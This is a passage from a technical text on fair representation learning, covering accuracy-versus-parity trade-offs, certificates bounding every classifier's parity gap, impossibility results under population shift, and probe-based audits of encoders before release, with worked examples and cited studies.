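| 8 | 76.0% | 0.02 |

The encoder at λ = 2 is less accurate than the one at λ = 1 and has a larger gap, so the producer can discard it. The other five form the curve of accuracy against gap. A reversal like the one at λ = 2 often means the training run went badly, and repeating it from a different random start may help.

If an organization has already set a maximum gap, the choice is simple. With a limit of 0.05, it would take the most accurate encoder that meets it, at λ = 4. Otherwise it can use Edwards and Storkey's score,

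accuracy − t × parity gap,

where t is the number of percentage points of accuracy the organization would give up to narrow the gap by one percentage point. At t = 0.25 the best choice in the table is λ = 1, and at t = 1 it is λ = 4. Choosing λ = 8 would require t to be above 5.5, because the last step gives up 5.5 points of accuracy to narrow the gap by one. Edwards and Storkey compared methods for values of t from 0 to 3, since a method that is best at one value may not be best at another.

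If one group's labels are unreliable, errors in the records may explain some or all of the apparent cost of a higher weight.

Random variation between training runs can make a weight look better than it is. For each weight, Madras and colleagues saved the encoder every 50 passes through the data, trained seven classifiers on each saved version, and kept the version with the lowest median sum of error and gap. They then trained seven new classifiers on unseen data and reported the median results. The new data matter because the best of many noisy results is usually partly due to luck.

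Some methods also respond more predictably to the weight than others. Zhou and colleagues varied the weight on the Adult and Heritage Health data. With their method, the parity gap and the accuracy both rose steadily with α. LAFTR's results hardly changed with the weight on Adult, and its accuracy fell sharply on Heritage Health. Gupta and colleagues' method often produced the same gap with different accuracies. Zhou and colleagues were testing their own method against competing methods, but unstable training would produce this pattern.

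An alternative is to adjust the weight λ during training, as Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague do in *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026). After each pass through the data, they raise λ if the ratio of selection rates is below a target and lower it if the ratio is above. The change is proportional to the gap, and λ stays between 0.1 and 1. Each connection in their networks has an adjustable curve instead of a single weight. The adversary sees only the classifier's output, so the method does not produce a representation that is safe to share, despite the paper's title.

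The researchers tested their method on 26,243 applications to study computer science at the University of California, Irvine, and compared it with adversarial training of ordinary networks using the same optimizer.

| | Adjustable curves and weight | Ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.5% | 77.8% |
| Parity gap by family income | 0.032 | 0.006 |
| Parity gap by whether parents attended college | 0.037 | 0.004 |

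The new method was more accurate but had larger gaps, so the comparison does not show that it handles the trade-off better. The paper also reports selection-rate ratios above 99% for the new method. If those ratios described the same decisions as the gaps, both gaps would be less than 0.01. A producer who uses an automatic rule like this one should still measure both groups' selection rates on new data before accepting the final weight.

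## Guaranteeing parity for every classifier built on a representation

The best possible adversary's advantage limits the parity gap of every classifier that uses a representation, but a trained adversary may perform far worse than the best one. A producer who wants to promise a regulator that no bank can misuse its records needs a number, called a certificate, that is very unlikely to be below the true limit. With a typical certificate, the producer can say with 95% confidence that no classifier trained on the representation will have a parity gap above 0.12.

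The confidence level applies to the random choice of the producer's sample. If the producer repeated the whole procedure with many fresh samples, at most 5% of the certificates would be too low. A correct certificate covers every classifier built on the representation, including one designed to discriminate.

### A representation with three values

Suppose an encoder gives each applicant one of three codes.

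| Code | Share of blue applicants | Share of green applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

Without randomness, a classifier that receives only the code must select either everyone with a given code or no one. Selecting code 1 takes 50% of blue applicants and 40% of green ones, a gap of 0.10. Adding code 2 leaves the gap at 0.10, and selecting codes 1 and 3 takes 70% of each group. None of the eight possible sets of codes gives a gap above 0.10. Selecting codes at random with fixed probabilities can't give a larger gap either, because the gap is then a weighted sum of the differences in the last column, with weights between 0 and 1. This maximum equals the total variation distance between the two groups' code distributions.

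The producer sees only a sample, so the true shares may differ from the observed ones. Suppose the sample contains n people from each group. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the chance that a given rule's observed difference is at least t below its true difference is at most exp(−nt²). With k codes there are 2ᵏ − 2 rules that select somebody and reject somebody. The chance that any of them is off by t is at most (2ᵏ − 2) × exp(−nt²), and setting this to 0.05 gives

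t = √( ln((2ᵏ − 2)/0.05) / n ).

With three codes and 1,000 people per group, t is 0.07, so an observed limit of 0.10 gives a certificate of 0.17. The table shows the certificates for other cases with the same observed limit.

| People sampled per group | 3 codes | 20 codes | 50 codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 100,000 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

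Counting fails for an ordinary neural encoder because it may give every person in the sample a different list of decimal numbers. A rule can then pick out exactly the blue people in the sample, so the observed limit is 1 even if the groups have identical distributions. A producer who wants a certificate has to know more about the data, restrict the encoder, or trust an adversary.

### Calculating the best adversary from known densities

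*Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) assumes that the producer knows each group's density, meaning how likely every possible record is in that group. For each representation, the best adversary then guesses the group in which it is more likely. An ordinary network can map many records to the same output, which makes those likelihoods too hard to compute. The paper therefore uses normalizing flows, which are networks that give every record its own output and can also run in reverse. Each group has its own flow, so the producer needs to know every new person's group.

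For a single feature x with output z, the density of the output is

density of z = density of x × |dx/dz|.

Suppose blue applicants' test results are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and green applicants' from 0 to 5, so the densities are 0.1 and 0.2. If the green flow doubles each result, the green results also range from 0 to 10 and their density halves to 0.1. The two groups now have the same distribution, so no adversary can tell them apart.

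For records made only of categories, the flow pairs record types across the two groups. The pairing with the smallest distance matches the most common type in one group with the most common type in the other, then the second most common, and so on. If half of blue applicants are teachers and half of green applicants are drivers, blue teachers and green drivers would share a code, whatever their qualifications. To preserve accuracy, Balunović and colleagues can restrict the matching to types with the same predicted label.

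Once the flows are ready, the producer simulates records from the known densities and counts how often the best adversary is right. With about 22,000 simulated records per group, the 95% upper bound is 0.02 above the estimated distance. Simulating more records takes only computing time.

In practice the producer must estimate the densities. If the estimates are wrong by total variation distances e₀ and e₁, the true limit is at most the calculated one plus e₀ + e₁, but the producer rarely knows the size of these errors. Balunović and colleagues suggest that regulators could set standards for density estimation, and acknowledge that the effects of poor estimates are largely unexplored. *FARE* cites the assumption that the densities are known as one reason the method does not provide a practical certificate.

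Balunović and colleagues used the Adult data to test the calculated limit against three methods of adversarial training. They attacked each representation with adversaries unlike those used in training.

| Method | Accuracy for income | Training-type adversary | Different adversary | Calculated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Forgetting | 85.99% | 66.68% | 74.50% | None |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 85.90% | 50.00% | 85.18% | None |
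| LAFTR | 86.09% | 72.05% | 84.58% | None |
| Fair normalizing flows | 84.43% | Not applicable | 59.56% | 61.12% |

MaxEnt-ARL appeared perfect when tested against the kind of adversary it was trained with, but a different kind identified people's sex 85% of the time. For the flows, the limit on an adversary's accuracy is 61.12%, which corresponds to an advantage of 2 × 0.6112 − 1 = 0.22, so no classifier's parity gap should exceed 0.22 if the density estimates are good. The adversary tested stayed below this limit, but a single test can't confirm that the limit holds for every adversary.

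The flows were about 1.5 percentage points less accurate than the other methods on Adult. On the Heritage Health data, they reduced one classifier's parity gap from 0.39 to 0.08 and lowered its accuracy by 3.9 points. Balunović and colleagues had also dropped features to make densities easier to estimate, which by itself lowered accuracy on Heritage Health from 80.1% to 76.1%. Accuracy falls much more when group and label are closely related. In data on crime in US communities, the groups' base rates were about 71% and 18%. Reducing the distance from 1.00 to 0.53 lowered accuracy there from 85% to 83%, but reducing it to 0.23 lowered accuracy to 69%.

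### Counting people in the leaves of a tree

The encoder in *FARE* is a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of questions into final sets called leaves. Everyone in a leaf gets the same representation, so the number of representations is limited and the producer can count the people with each one instead of using densities. In one tree with six leaves, for example, a single leaf held all university graduates over 24 who worked in managerial, business or scientific jobs.

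Training chooses questions that separate qualified from unqualified people while keeping the groups mixed. For a share p, the Gini impurity is 2p(1 − p), which is 0 when everyone is alike and 0.5 for an even mix. Each leaf's score, where lower is better, is

(1 − γ) × (impurity of labels) + γ × (0.5 − impurity of groups).

With γ = 0.5, a leaf where 90% are qualified scores 0.09 if half are blue and 0.25 if 90% are blue, so training avoids the second kind of leaf.

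The certificate allows separately for error in the groups' shares of the population, in the mix of groups within each leaf, and in the average over leaves. The total chance of error is 5%. The producer needs data not used to build the tree, and the people in it must be drawn independently from the population. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the data or the kind of classifier.

This caution makes the certificate looser. In the three-code example, with 10,000 people in each of the procedure's three samples, the certificate would be about 0.18. The simpler calculation above gives 0.13 from a single sample of 5,000 people per group, because it bounds the selection rates directly.

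A tree with more leaves preserves more information but has fewer people in each leaf. One experiment compared trees with different maximum numbers of leaves, under settings that favoured either fairness or accuracy.

| Maximum leaves | Favouring fairness: accuracy | Measured gap | Certificate | Favouring accuracy: accuracy | Measured gap | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73.5% | 0.001 | 0.028 | 78.6% | 0.081 | 0.138 |
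| 8 | 77.3% | 0.007 | 0.041 | 80.2% | 0.080 | 0.163 |
| 50 | 77.7% | 0.004 | 0.082 | 81.2% | 0.058 | 0.303 |

In the last three columns, increasing the number of leaves from 3 to 50 reduced the measured gap but more than doubled the certificate. The measured gap comes from one ordinary classifier, while the certificate must also cover classifiers that exploit small leaves where one group dominates.

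On the main datasets, the most accurate trees came within 1.5 percentage points of classifiers trained on the original records. One representation of Heritage Health had a measured gap of 0.262 between age groups and a certificate of 0.391. The researchers then trained 24 more classifiers on it, half of them to predict age group instead of health, and every gap stayed below 0.391.

Transfer tasks were harder. For one medical condition, the best tree with a measured gap of at most 0.20 was 69.8% accurate, compared with 75.0% for fair normalizing flows. For another, the tree chosen the same way had a certificate of 0.73, high enough to allow a rule that selects 80% of one age group and 7% of the other.

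### Choosing the tolerance and confidence in advance

A producer using trees learns the certificate only after training. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, let the producer set a maximum gap and a confidence level at the start. The method then works as follows:

1. Set part of the data aside.
2. On the rest, train a variational autoencoder under the constraint that an estimated upper bound on the gap stays within the tolerance.
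3. Train a separate adversary to predict group from the finished representation.
4. Run this adversary on the data set aside, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the groups in how often it guesses "blue".
5. Release the encoder if the whole interval lies within the tolerance. Otherwise, report "No Solution Found".

Suppose the tolerance is 0.12, the confidence level is 90%, and the adversary guesses "blue" for 50% of blue people and 40% of green people. With 2,000 people per group set aside, the upper end of the interval is 0.126 and the encoder fails, but with 5,000 it is 0.116 and the encoder passes.

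The producer is not allowed to keep testing new encoders on the same held-out data until one passes. If each unfair encoder had a 10% chance of passing by luck, ten independent attempts would produce at least one false pass 65% of the time.

The interval accounts for sampling error but not for a weak adversary. The proof assumes the best possible adversary, so if the trained one misses a pattern, an unfair encoder can pass no matter how much data the producer sets aside. The guarantee is therefore weaker than the tree's, although the encoder can return any numbers. The interval also relies on a t-test, which needs a large sample.

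Luo and colleagues ran 20 trials per setting on the Adult, Heritage Health and California income data, at 90% confidence. Their method kept the measured gap within the tolerance in at least 90% of trials and returned an encoder in at least 90%. Most of the other methods often exceeded the tolerance, especially when the new task was to predict group. The tree encoder also stayed within the tolerance, but its certificates were often several times as large, and it tended to predict less well. With only 20 trials per setting, even 20 successes are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 14%.

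Very strict parity requirements removed most of the useful information from the representations. With a tolerance of 0.035 and 99% confidence on Adult, the best encoders produced representations that predicted income with an AUC of 0.59. Other settings returned no encoder, or one with an AUC of 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Luo and colleagues also tried bounding mutual information, which needs no adversary, but the bound was so conservative that using it removed far more information than the tolerance required.

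### No certificate covers every population

All these guarantees apply only to the population that supplied the data. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) proved in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that every such guarantee needs a restriction of this kind. If a fixed representation permits a classifier that does not give everyone the same decision, that classifier is extremely unfair in some population.

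The proof starts with a classifier that selects one person and rejects another. Some blue person and some green person must then get different decisions. If the two people have different colors, they are that pair. If they have the same color, anyone of the other color gets a different decision from one of them. In a population where every blue applicant has that blue person's record and every green applicant has that green person's record, the classifier selects everyone in one group and nobody in the other, so the parity gap is 1.

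A randomized encoder can partly avoid this result. If each person receives code 1 with a probability between 0.45 and 0.55, and code 2 otherwise, the parity gap cannot exceed 0.10 in any population. But the code then contains almost no information about anyone, so it is nearly useless for prediction.

A certificate can also fail on much less extreme populations. Suppose the programme keeps its three-code encoder, but the next year's green applicants come from different schools.

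| Code | Blue, both years | Green, first year | Green, second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

A classifier that selects applicants with code 1 now accepts 50% of blue applicants and 20% of green ones. The largest possible gap has risen from 0.10 to 0.30, although the encoder and the classifier have not changed. A certificate of 0.12 issued in the first year was correct for that year's population but does not apply to the second year's.

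When the groups' distributions change, the new gap is at most the old bound plus the total variation distances that the two groups have moved. In the example, the blue group has not moved and the green group has moved by 0.20, so the new bound is 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30, which equals the actual gap. This bound follows from the triangle inequality, which also accounts for the estimation errors in fair normalizing flows.

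Lechner and colleagues explain that earlier work could report fair representations because the designer had access to the population used for evaluation. They doubt that such access is realistic, since applicants differ between universities, courses, bank branches and years. They prove that some population breaks the guarantee, but whether a particular branch's applicants resemble that population has to be measured.

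### Employers, branches and years

Even if a large combined population has a parity certificate, there may be gaps within the smaller groups that make it up. Suppose a credit bureau serves two banks of equal size and tests the three codes on all their applicants together.

| Population | Blue shares of codes 1, 2, 3 | Green shares of codes 1, 2, 3 | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bank | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.30 |
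| Second bank | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.30 |
| Both together | 0.35, 0.3, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.3, 0.35 | 0 |

With enough data, the bureau could certify a gap close to zero even if each bank had a gap of 0.30, so it needs a separate certificate for each bank. For a branch with only 200 applicants per group, the sampling allowance with three codes is 0.15, which raises an observed limit of 0.10 to a certified limit of 0.25.

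A change in group sizes alone does not affect the expected gap, because parity compares rates within groups. Lechner and colleagues describe a branch with 80 applicants from one group and 37 from the other, where the training data had 10,000 and 20,000. But a certificate limits the gap in the population, not in each small batch of decisions. At this branch, chance differences of about 10 percentage points would be common if the rule selects about half of each group.

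Changes in base rates are more serious. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) studies populations in which the share of qualified people changes, but the kinds of records that qualified and unqualified people have stay the same. Suppose a rule selects 60% of qualified and 20% of unqualified blue applicants, and 70% and 30% of green ones. If 50% of blue applicants and 25% of green applicants are qualified, the rule selects 40% of each group. If the green base rate rises to 50%, the rule selects 50% of green applicants, and the gap in selection rates becomes 0.10.

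Asiaee and Aryan prove that parity survives such a change only if, in both groups, the product

(change in base rate) × (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

is the same. A rule that ignores qualifications satisfies this, since both products are zero. A useful rule satisfies it only if the changes happen to balance. Under the same assumption, the limit for all classifiers can rise by at most the sum of the two changes in base rate, so a producer who knows that one base rate has moved by 0.05 can add 0.05 to an old certificate.

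Another approach is to certify one classifier for all populations close to the sampled one. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, measure closeness by how far people's features would have to move. Suppose a score is the only feature, the cut-off is 0.5, and nobody's score can move by more than 0.02. If 3% of blue applicants score within 0.02 below the cut-off and 4% of green applicants score within 0.02 above it, the blue selection rate could rise by 3 points and the green rate fall by 4, widening a gap of 0.10 to 0.17. The method does not cover changes in base rates, because it holds fixed the number of people with each combination of group and label. It also does not certify any other classifier.

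### When to recompute a certificate

| Change | New certificate? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new classifier or label, with the same population | No | The certificate covers every rule, and parity does not use the label |
| More applicants from one group, with the same mix of records | No | Rates within each group stay the same |
| A new employer, branch, year or recruiting campaign | Yes | The mix of records within a group may differ |
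| Unequal changes in base rates | Yes | The distribution of any informative representation is likely to change |
| A retrained encoder | Yes | The groups' shares of each code change |
| Extra data from the user | Yes, for the combined data | Two features can each hide group but reveal it together |

The first row applies only to parity. Lechner and colleagues show that a certificate for equalized odds cannot be reused as freely across tasks, even within one population. If a representation permits perfect predictions for two tasks whose labels are neither identical nor exact opposites, it can guarantee equalized odds for both only if the groups have equal base rates in each task.

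Recomputing a tree's certificate requires a fresh sample of records and group memberships, but no labels, so the bureau could check each bank's new applicants before anyone knows who will repay. If fifty banks each have a certificate at 95% confidence, two or three of the certificates could be too low. To be 95% confident in all fifty at once, the bureau would need 99.9% confidence in each. With three codes, this increases the sampling allowance by about 35%.

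## Testing a representation before it is released

A producer whose encoder has no certificate has to test the representation instead. The main tool is a probe, a classifier trained to recover group membership from the representation. A probe's advantage, like an adversary's, is the sum of its success rates in the two groups, minus 1. A user who used the probe's guesses as decisions would have a parity gap of that size. An audit can therefore show that a representation is unsafe, but it cannot prove safety, because a better probe might succeed where the first one failed.

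The table sets out an audit for a producer who will tolerate a gap of at most 0.10. Each gap or advantage in the table is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

| Step | What to do | Stop the release if |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out data | Train the encoder on one part, train probes and classifiers on another, and test on a third | The same people appear in two parts, or a group is too small to test |
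| Probe | Train several kinds of probe | Any probe's advantage exceeds 0.10 |
| Intended task | Train several classifiers and measure their gaps at many thresholds | Any gap exceeds 0.10, or an uncorrected classifier with random rejections does as well |
| Transfer tasks | Repeat on tasks unrelated to the training task | Any gap exceeds 0.10 or the gap without correction |
| Threshold adjustment | Compare accuracy at the same gap | The only user could lawfully adjust thresholds and would lose less accuracy |
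| Random seeds | Repeat the training from different random starts | Any run with the encoder to be released fails an earlier test |

### Holding out data

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), He, Li and colleagues show how much the choice of test data matters. They encoded celebrity photographs with four large image models, then applied LEACE, which makes two groups' average representations equal. They tested 85 pairs, each made up of a task and an attribute to hide, and measured each probe's AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

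| Probe | Tested on | Average AUC, by image model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | The data used to fit LEACE | 0.5 exactly |
| Linear | New people | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| Neural network | New people | 0.863 to 0.903 |

If two groups have equal averages, the best linear probe on those data gives everyone the same score. The first result, an AUC of 0.5, was therefore certain in advance and provides no evidence about new people. He and colleagues also kept all photographs of each person in the same part of the data, so that a classifier could not succeed by recognizing faces.

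Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026), in *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, describe two other ways to get a misleading probe AUC of 0.5. If the test uses people from the encoder's training data, the encoder may have learned to hide the groups of those particular people. If the probe has memorized its training data, its predictions for anyone else may be random. They think these mistakes explain the perfect results in some earlier research on recommender systems. Their own best system, tested only on new users, still had a probe AUC of about 0.6.

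A large dataset makes it easy to avoid both problems. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) used 60% of its tabular data to train encoders, 10% to choose settings, 10% to train probes and 20% for testing. The test set needs enough people from the smaller group. With 1,000 people per group, the confidence interval for a gap extends at most 0.044 to either side. With 200 per group, it can extend 0.098, so even a measured gap of zero would barely pass a limit of 0.10.

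### Probing for group membership

Most studies report a probe's AUC instead of its advantage, but one limits the other. The AUC is the area under a curve that plots the blue selection rate against the green one as the threshold changes. If no threshold produces a gap above D, the curve is never more than D above the diagonal, and the area under it is at most 1 − (1 − D)²/2. Rearranging gives

largest gap ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − AUC)).

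An AUC of 0.60 therefore implies that some threshold gives a gap of at least 0.11, and an AUC of 0.90 implies a gap of at least 0.55. If the limit on the gap is 0.10, an AUC above 0.595 should stop the release. The gap may still be too large at a lower AUC, so the producer should calculate the advantage as well.

#### Eight methods on six datasets

For *10 Years of Fair Representations* (2024), Mattia Cerrato and colleagues tested eight methods, using about 225,000 model fits and 110,000 automated probe fits. Their data were Adult, COMPAS, German credit, a bank's marketing records, and census data on income in Alaska and Hawaii. They chose these two states because complex classifiers predicted race there much better than linear ones did, which suggested that hiding race would be hard.

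For each method, they randomly split each dataset 15 times and, for each split, tried 100 combinations of settings to find the most accurate one. They then retrained the method with eleven different weights on fairness. For each resulting representation, automated software searched many kinds of classifier for the one that best predicted people's groups, then tested it on held-out people.

The eight methods performed about equally well when judged by their decisions, and most became fairer as the weight on fairness rose. But their probe results differed clearly. The probes did little better than guessing at high weights on the four methods that add randomness to the representation or round it coarsely. They did much better than guessing at many or all weights on the other four, which produce exact, unrounded numbers. One of these four, an adversarial method, had the best balance of accuracy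 and fairness on COMPAS, but its representation still revealed people's ethnicity.

The 2013 prototype method was also among the four that leaked. Cerrato and colleagues tested the AIF360 toolkit's version, which returns continuous numbers and always encodes the same data the same way. Their result does not apply to a version that draws one prototype at random for each person. One of the four more successful methods rounds its outputs without randomness, which suggests that coarse rounding can be enough.

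#### Later tests

Parikh and colleagues used five kinds of probe on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks, after removing half of one group's positive cases. No method removed group information completely. On the tabular data, the strongest probe's AUC ranged from 0.63 to 0.93 without correction and from 0.52 to 0.58 with the most successful encoders. On the X-rays, it fell from 0.98 to 0.62 and 0.64, which would still fail a limit of 0.10.

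Several kinds of probe are worth trying because the best one varies. On one representation of COMPAS, Parikh and colleagues' logistic regression had an AUC of 0.52, while a set of decision trees reached 0.56. Making one kind of probe larger may help less. *FairNVT* (2026) reports that increasing a neural probe from 3 hidden layers to 10 raised its accuracy by only about 1%. In *FairSplit* (2026), a neural probe with two hidden layers recovered group membership from the supposedly fair part of the paper's own representation in every setting. On a rival method, the same kind of probe had an average accuracy across the two groups of 68.9% in one test and 79.3% in another, which correspond to advantages of 0.38 and 0.59.

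Some results are better. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a tree-based probe's AUC fell to 0.542 at the strongest reported setting. By the formula above, that AUC guarantees only that some threshold has a gap of at least 0.04.

The producer should train new probes after the encoder is finished instead of relying on the adversary from training. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) describes an encoder whose adversary became steadily worse at predicting the hidden attributes during training, but a classifier trained afterwards could still recover them.

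A probe that cannot predict group from the original records, where the information is known to be present, is too weak to use. To estimate how well a probe would appear to do by chance, He and colleagues also shuffled the attribute it had to predict. In one small medical dataset, they counted only an AUC above 0.578 as evidence of a leak.

#### Encoders that add noise

An encoder that adds randomness needs a further test if users can obtain several encodings of the same person. Suppose the groups' average values of Z differ by 1, and the encoder adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5. The best probe has an advantage of 0.08 when it uses one encoding of each person. If a user averages 50 encodings of each person, the standard deviation of the noise falls to 5/√50 = 0.71 and the advantage rises to 0.52. *FairNVT* tested averages of 5 and 50 noisy copies and found that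 averaging made the hidden attribute easier to recover. The producer can prevent this by drawing one encoding for each person and returning the same one every time.

#### Probes within a label

A probe trained on everyone tests for marginal invariance. If the aim is equalized odds, the producer must instead test people with positive labels and people with negative labels separately. Parikh and colleagues' results on Dutch census data show the difference.

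| Aim of the encoder | Probe AUC, everyone | Strongest probe AUC, within a label |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal invariance | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Class-conditional invariance | 0.68 | 0.56 |

Each encoder passes or nearly passes the test for its own aim and clearly fails the other.

Comparing a probe with a prediction from the label alone can also be misleading, because a representation can predict an attribute less well than the label does and still add information to it. He et al. applied LEACE to chest X-rays that a hospital might share for detecting a collapsed lung, and tried to hide whether a patient had a chest tube. The diagnosis alone predicts a tube with an AUC of 0.886, because the two usually occur together. The best probe on the representation reached only 0.804, but among patients with the same diagnosis, a probe still had an AUC of 0.771.

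### Why exact numbers can preserve group information

Cerrato and colleagues explain the leaks with a theorem about one-to-one layers, in which different inputs always produce different outputs. Anyone who knows such layers can run them backwards and recover the original record from the representation. The representation therefore contains exactly as much information about group as the record did:

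I(Z; A) = I(X; A).

The paper applies the theorem to encoders without randomness whose activation function is one-to-one. An activation function is the curve a layer applies to each of its outputs, such as the S-shaped sigmoid. The paper states that the result holds even when a layer has fewer outputs than inputs.

This last claim is too strong. Before applying the curve, a layer calculates weighted sums of its inputs, and different inputs can have the same sum. If a layer adds two numbers and outputs only the total, (1, 3) and (2, 2) both become 4. On continuous data, a layer that reduces the number of dimensions cannot be one-to-one over the whole space of inputs.

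The earlier blood marker example shows that such a layer can remove group information entirely. Healthy women have a level of 10, healthy men have 20, and illness adds 15. An encoder takes the marker level and subtracts a weight if the patient is a man.

| Weight | Healthy women | Healthy men | Ill women | Ill men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| 9.99 | 10 | 10.01 | 25 | 25.01 |

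With a weight of exactly 10, the representation predicts illness perfectly and reveals nothing about sex, even though the encoder uses no randomness. But with a weight of 9.99, the representation's second decimal place reveals every patient's sex. Rounding to whole numbers makes the two encoders identical.

If a dataset contains a finite number of different records, almost every choice of weights gives each record its own output, as the weight 9.99 does here. The theorem then applies unless training finds one of the exceptional weights exactly. This helps explain why leaks are common, but it doesn't prove that an exact encoder must leak. Information that remains in principle may also be hard to use. Cerrato and colleagues point out that a classifier may be unable to separate groups whose records are very close together.

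The theorem does not cover ReLU, a common activation function that turns negative numbers into zero. Cerrato and colleagues tested a version of the adversarial method that used ReLU and found that it did not consistently remove group information either.

### Testing the intended task

A leaking representation can still produce small gaps in decisions for another reason, which Cerrato and colleagues also identify. When group and label are related, a classifier that predicts the label badly will often select the groups at similar rates. In the running example, 50% of blue applicants and 20% of green applicants are qualified. Suppose a classifier treats equally qualified people alike in both groups.

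| Classifier | Qualified people selected | Unqualified people selected | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 10% | 86.5% | 0.21 |
| Weak | 60% | 40% | 60.0% | 0.06 |
| Good, with half its selections cancelled at random | 40% | 5% | 75.8% | 0.105 |

The weak classifier would stay within a limit of 0.10 even if the representation hid nothing. A user who trained a better classifier on the same data could then get a gap of 0.21 or more. An audit should therefore use several strong classifiers and report accuracy along with the gap.

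The last row is a simple baseline. Randomly cancelling half of an uncorrected classifier's selections halves the gap, so a representation that allows 75% accuracy with a gap of 0.105 does no better than random rejection.

#### Probes and recommendations

The producer needs both tests, because probe results are a poor guide to how much what people receive differs. Vassøy and colleagues studied this in film recommendation systems, using many artificial datasets and MovieLens, a dataset of about 6,000 users and 3,500 films. For each system, they measured how well a probe could predict a user's gender or age group from the representation, and how well a classifier could predict it from the 40 films the system recommended.

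On MovieLens, the recommendations revealed almost nothing about gender or age once the probe's AUC had fallen to about 0.6. Lowering the AUC further would probably have made the recommendations less useful without making them more equal. Systems with the same probe AUC could differ considerably in how much their recommendations revealed. The system that did better on MovieLens did worse on artificial data where the groups had more similar tastes. Vassøy and colleagues conclude that the probe result is at best an upper limit on the differences in recommendations.

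*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compared image classifiers trained on biased data with one trained on balanced data. Probes recovered group membership about equally well from all of them, even though the balanced classifier had much higher accuracy on its worst-performing group.

The probe matters more when other organizations will use the representation. A company that shows people only its own recommendations can concentrate on testing those recommendations. A credit bureau that sends representations to fifty banks also needs to test what information the representations contain, because one bank may use information that another bank's classifier ignores.

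### Testing tasks the encoder was not trained for

To find out how well representations serve other users, Pouget and colleagues created TransFair, a benchmark made up mostly of transfer tasks. They set four criteria for its data:

- There should be enough records for reliable tests, and at least one transfer task should be largely unrelated to the training task.
- The group attribute should matter for every task. A classifier trained without correction should have a parity gap between 0.05 and 0.5.
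- The tasks should range from closely related to the training task to almost unrelated. The measure is the share of people who have the same label on both tasks.
- Each task should be neither too easy nor too hard. An uncorrected classifier should be between 70% and 90% accurate, and more than 5 percentage points better than always guessing the commoner label.

Two datasets met the criteria. One contains 183,896 census records from California, with sex as the group attribute. The other is Heritage Health, with patients grouped by whether they are over 60. Each has a training task and four transfer tasks. The table shows the transfer tasks most and least closely related to the training task.

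| Data | Task | Same label as training task | Gap without correction | Accuracy without correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Income above $50,000 (training task) | 100% | 0.065 | 80.0% |
| Census | Earnings | 86.3% | 0.066 | 84.2% |
| Census | Weeks worked | 54.5% | 0.054 | 82.1% |
| Health | Index of serious illness (training task) | 100% | 0.358 | 75.1% |
| Health | Metabolic disorders | 70.3% | 0.394 | 78.4% |
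| Health | A group of miscellaneous conditions | 50.0% | 0.201 | 78.4% |

The census tasks barely satisfy the second criterion, so they leave little room for a method to reduce the gap. Pouget and colleagues measure how closely two tasks are related by how often their labels agree, and they treat 50% agreement as independence. This is only correct when at least one task has equal numbers of positive and negative labels. If 90% of people have a negative label on each of two unrelated tasks, 82% will have the same label on both.

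#### Larger gaps than with no correction

Pouget and colleagues tested five methods, including decision trees, normalizing flows and two that limit information. Each method learned its representation using only the training task's labels. For each task, the researchers then trained a small neural network on the representation.

All five methods did reasonably well on closely related tasks and much worse on weakly related ones. On some weakly related health tasks, classifiers trained on the representations meant to be fair had larger parity gaps than classifiers trained on the original data. The decision tree seemed best on the training tasks, but it was no better than one of the other methods on some of the transfer tasks. A tree trained directly on the transfer tasks' labels gave reasonable results, so the tasks themselves were feasible.

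Discarding useful features can widen the gap in selection rates if some group information remains. Suppose that 60% of blue people and 40% of green people have a positive label on a new task, and one feature in the original data determines the label. A perfect classifier would have a gap of 0.20. An encoder trained for another task discards this feature and keeps only a code that 80% of blue people and 20% of green people have. Among people with the code, 56% have a positive label, compared with 44% of the others. The most accurate classifier that uses the code therefore selects everyone who has it, which gives a gap of 0.60 and an accuracy of 56%.

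#### Adding a reconstruction loss

One possible remedy is to train the encoder to preserve the original record rather than to predict one label. Pouget and colleagues tried this with three of the methods. The decision tree improved considerably on weakly related tasks but got worse on closely related ones. The other two methods improved slightly on some tasks, such as predicting weeks worked, but still did badly on others, such as the miscellaneous health conditions.

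Pouget and colleagues allowed the improved trees up to 12,800 leaves, but above 200 leaves it is generally impossible to calculate the certificate that limits every user's gap.

A producer can apply the same four criteria to its own data. A credit bureau that trained its encoder to predict missed mortgage payments might also test predictions of insurance claims or changes of address. If the gaps are small but the classifiers for these additional tasks are hardly better than guessing, the bureau can still release the representation for the original task, with a warning that it is not suitable for others.

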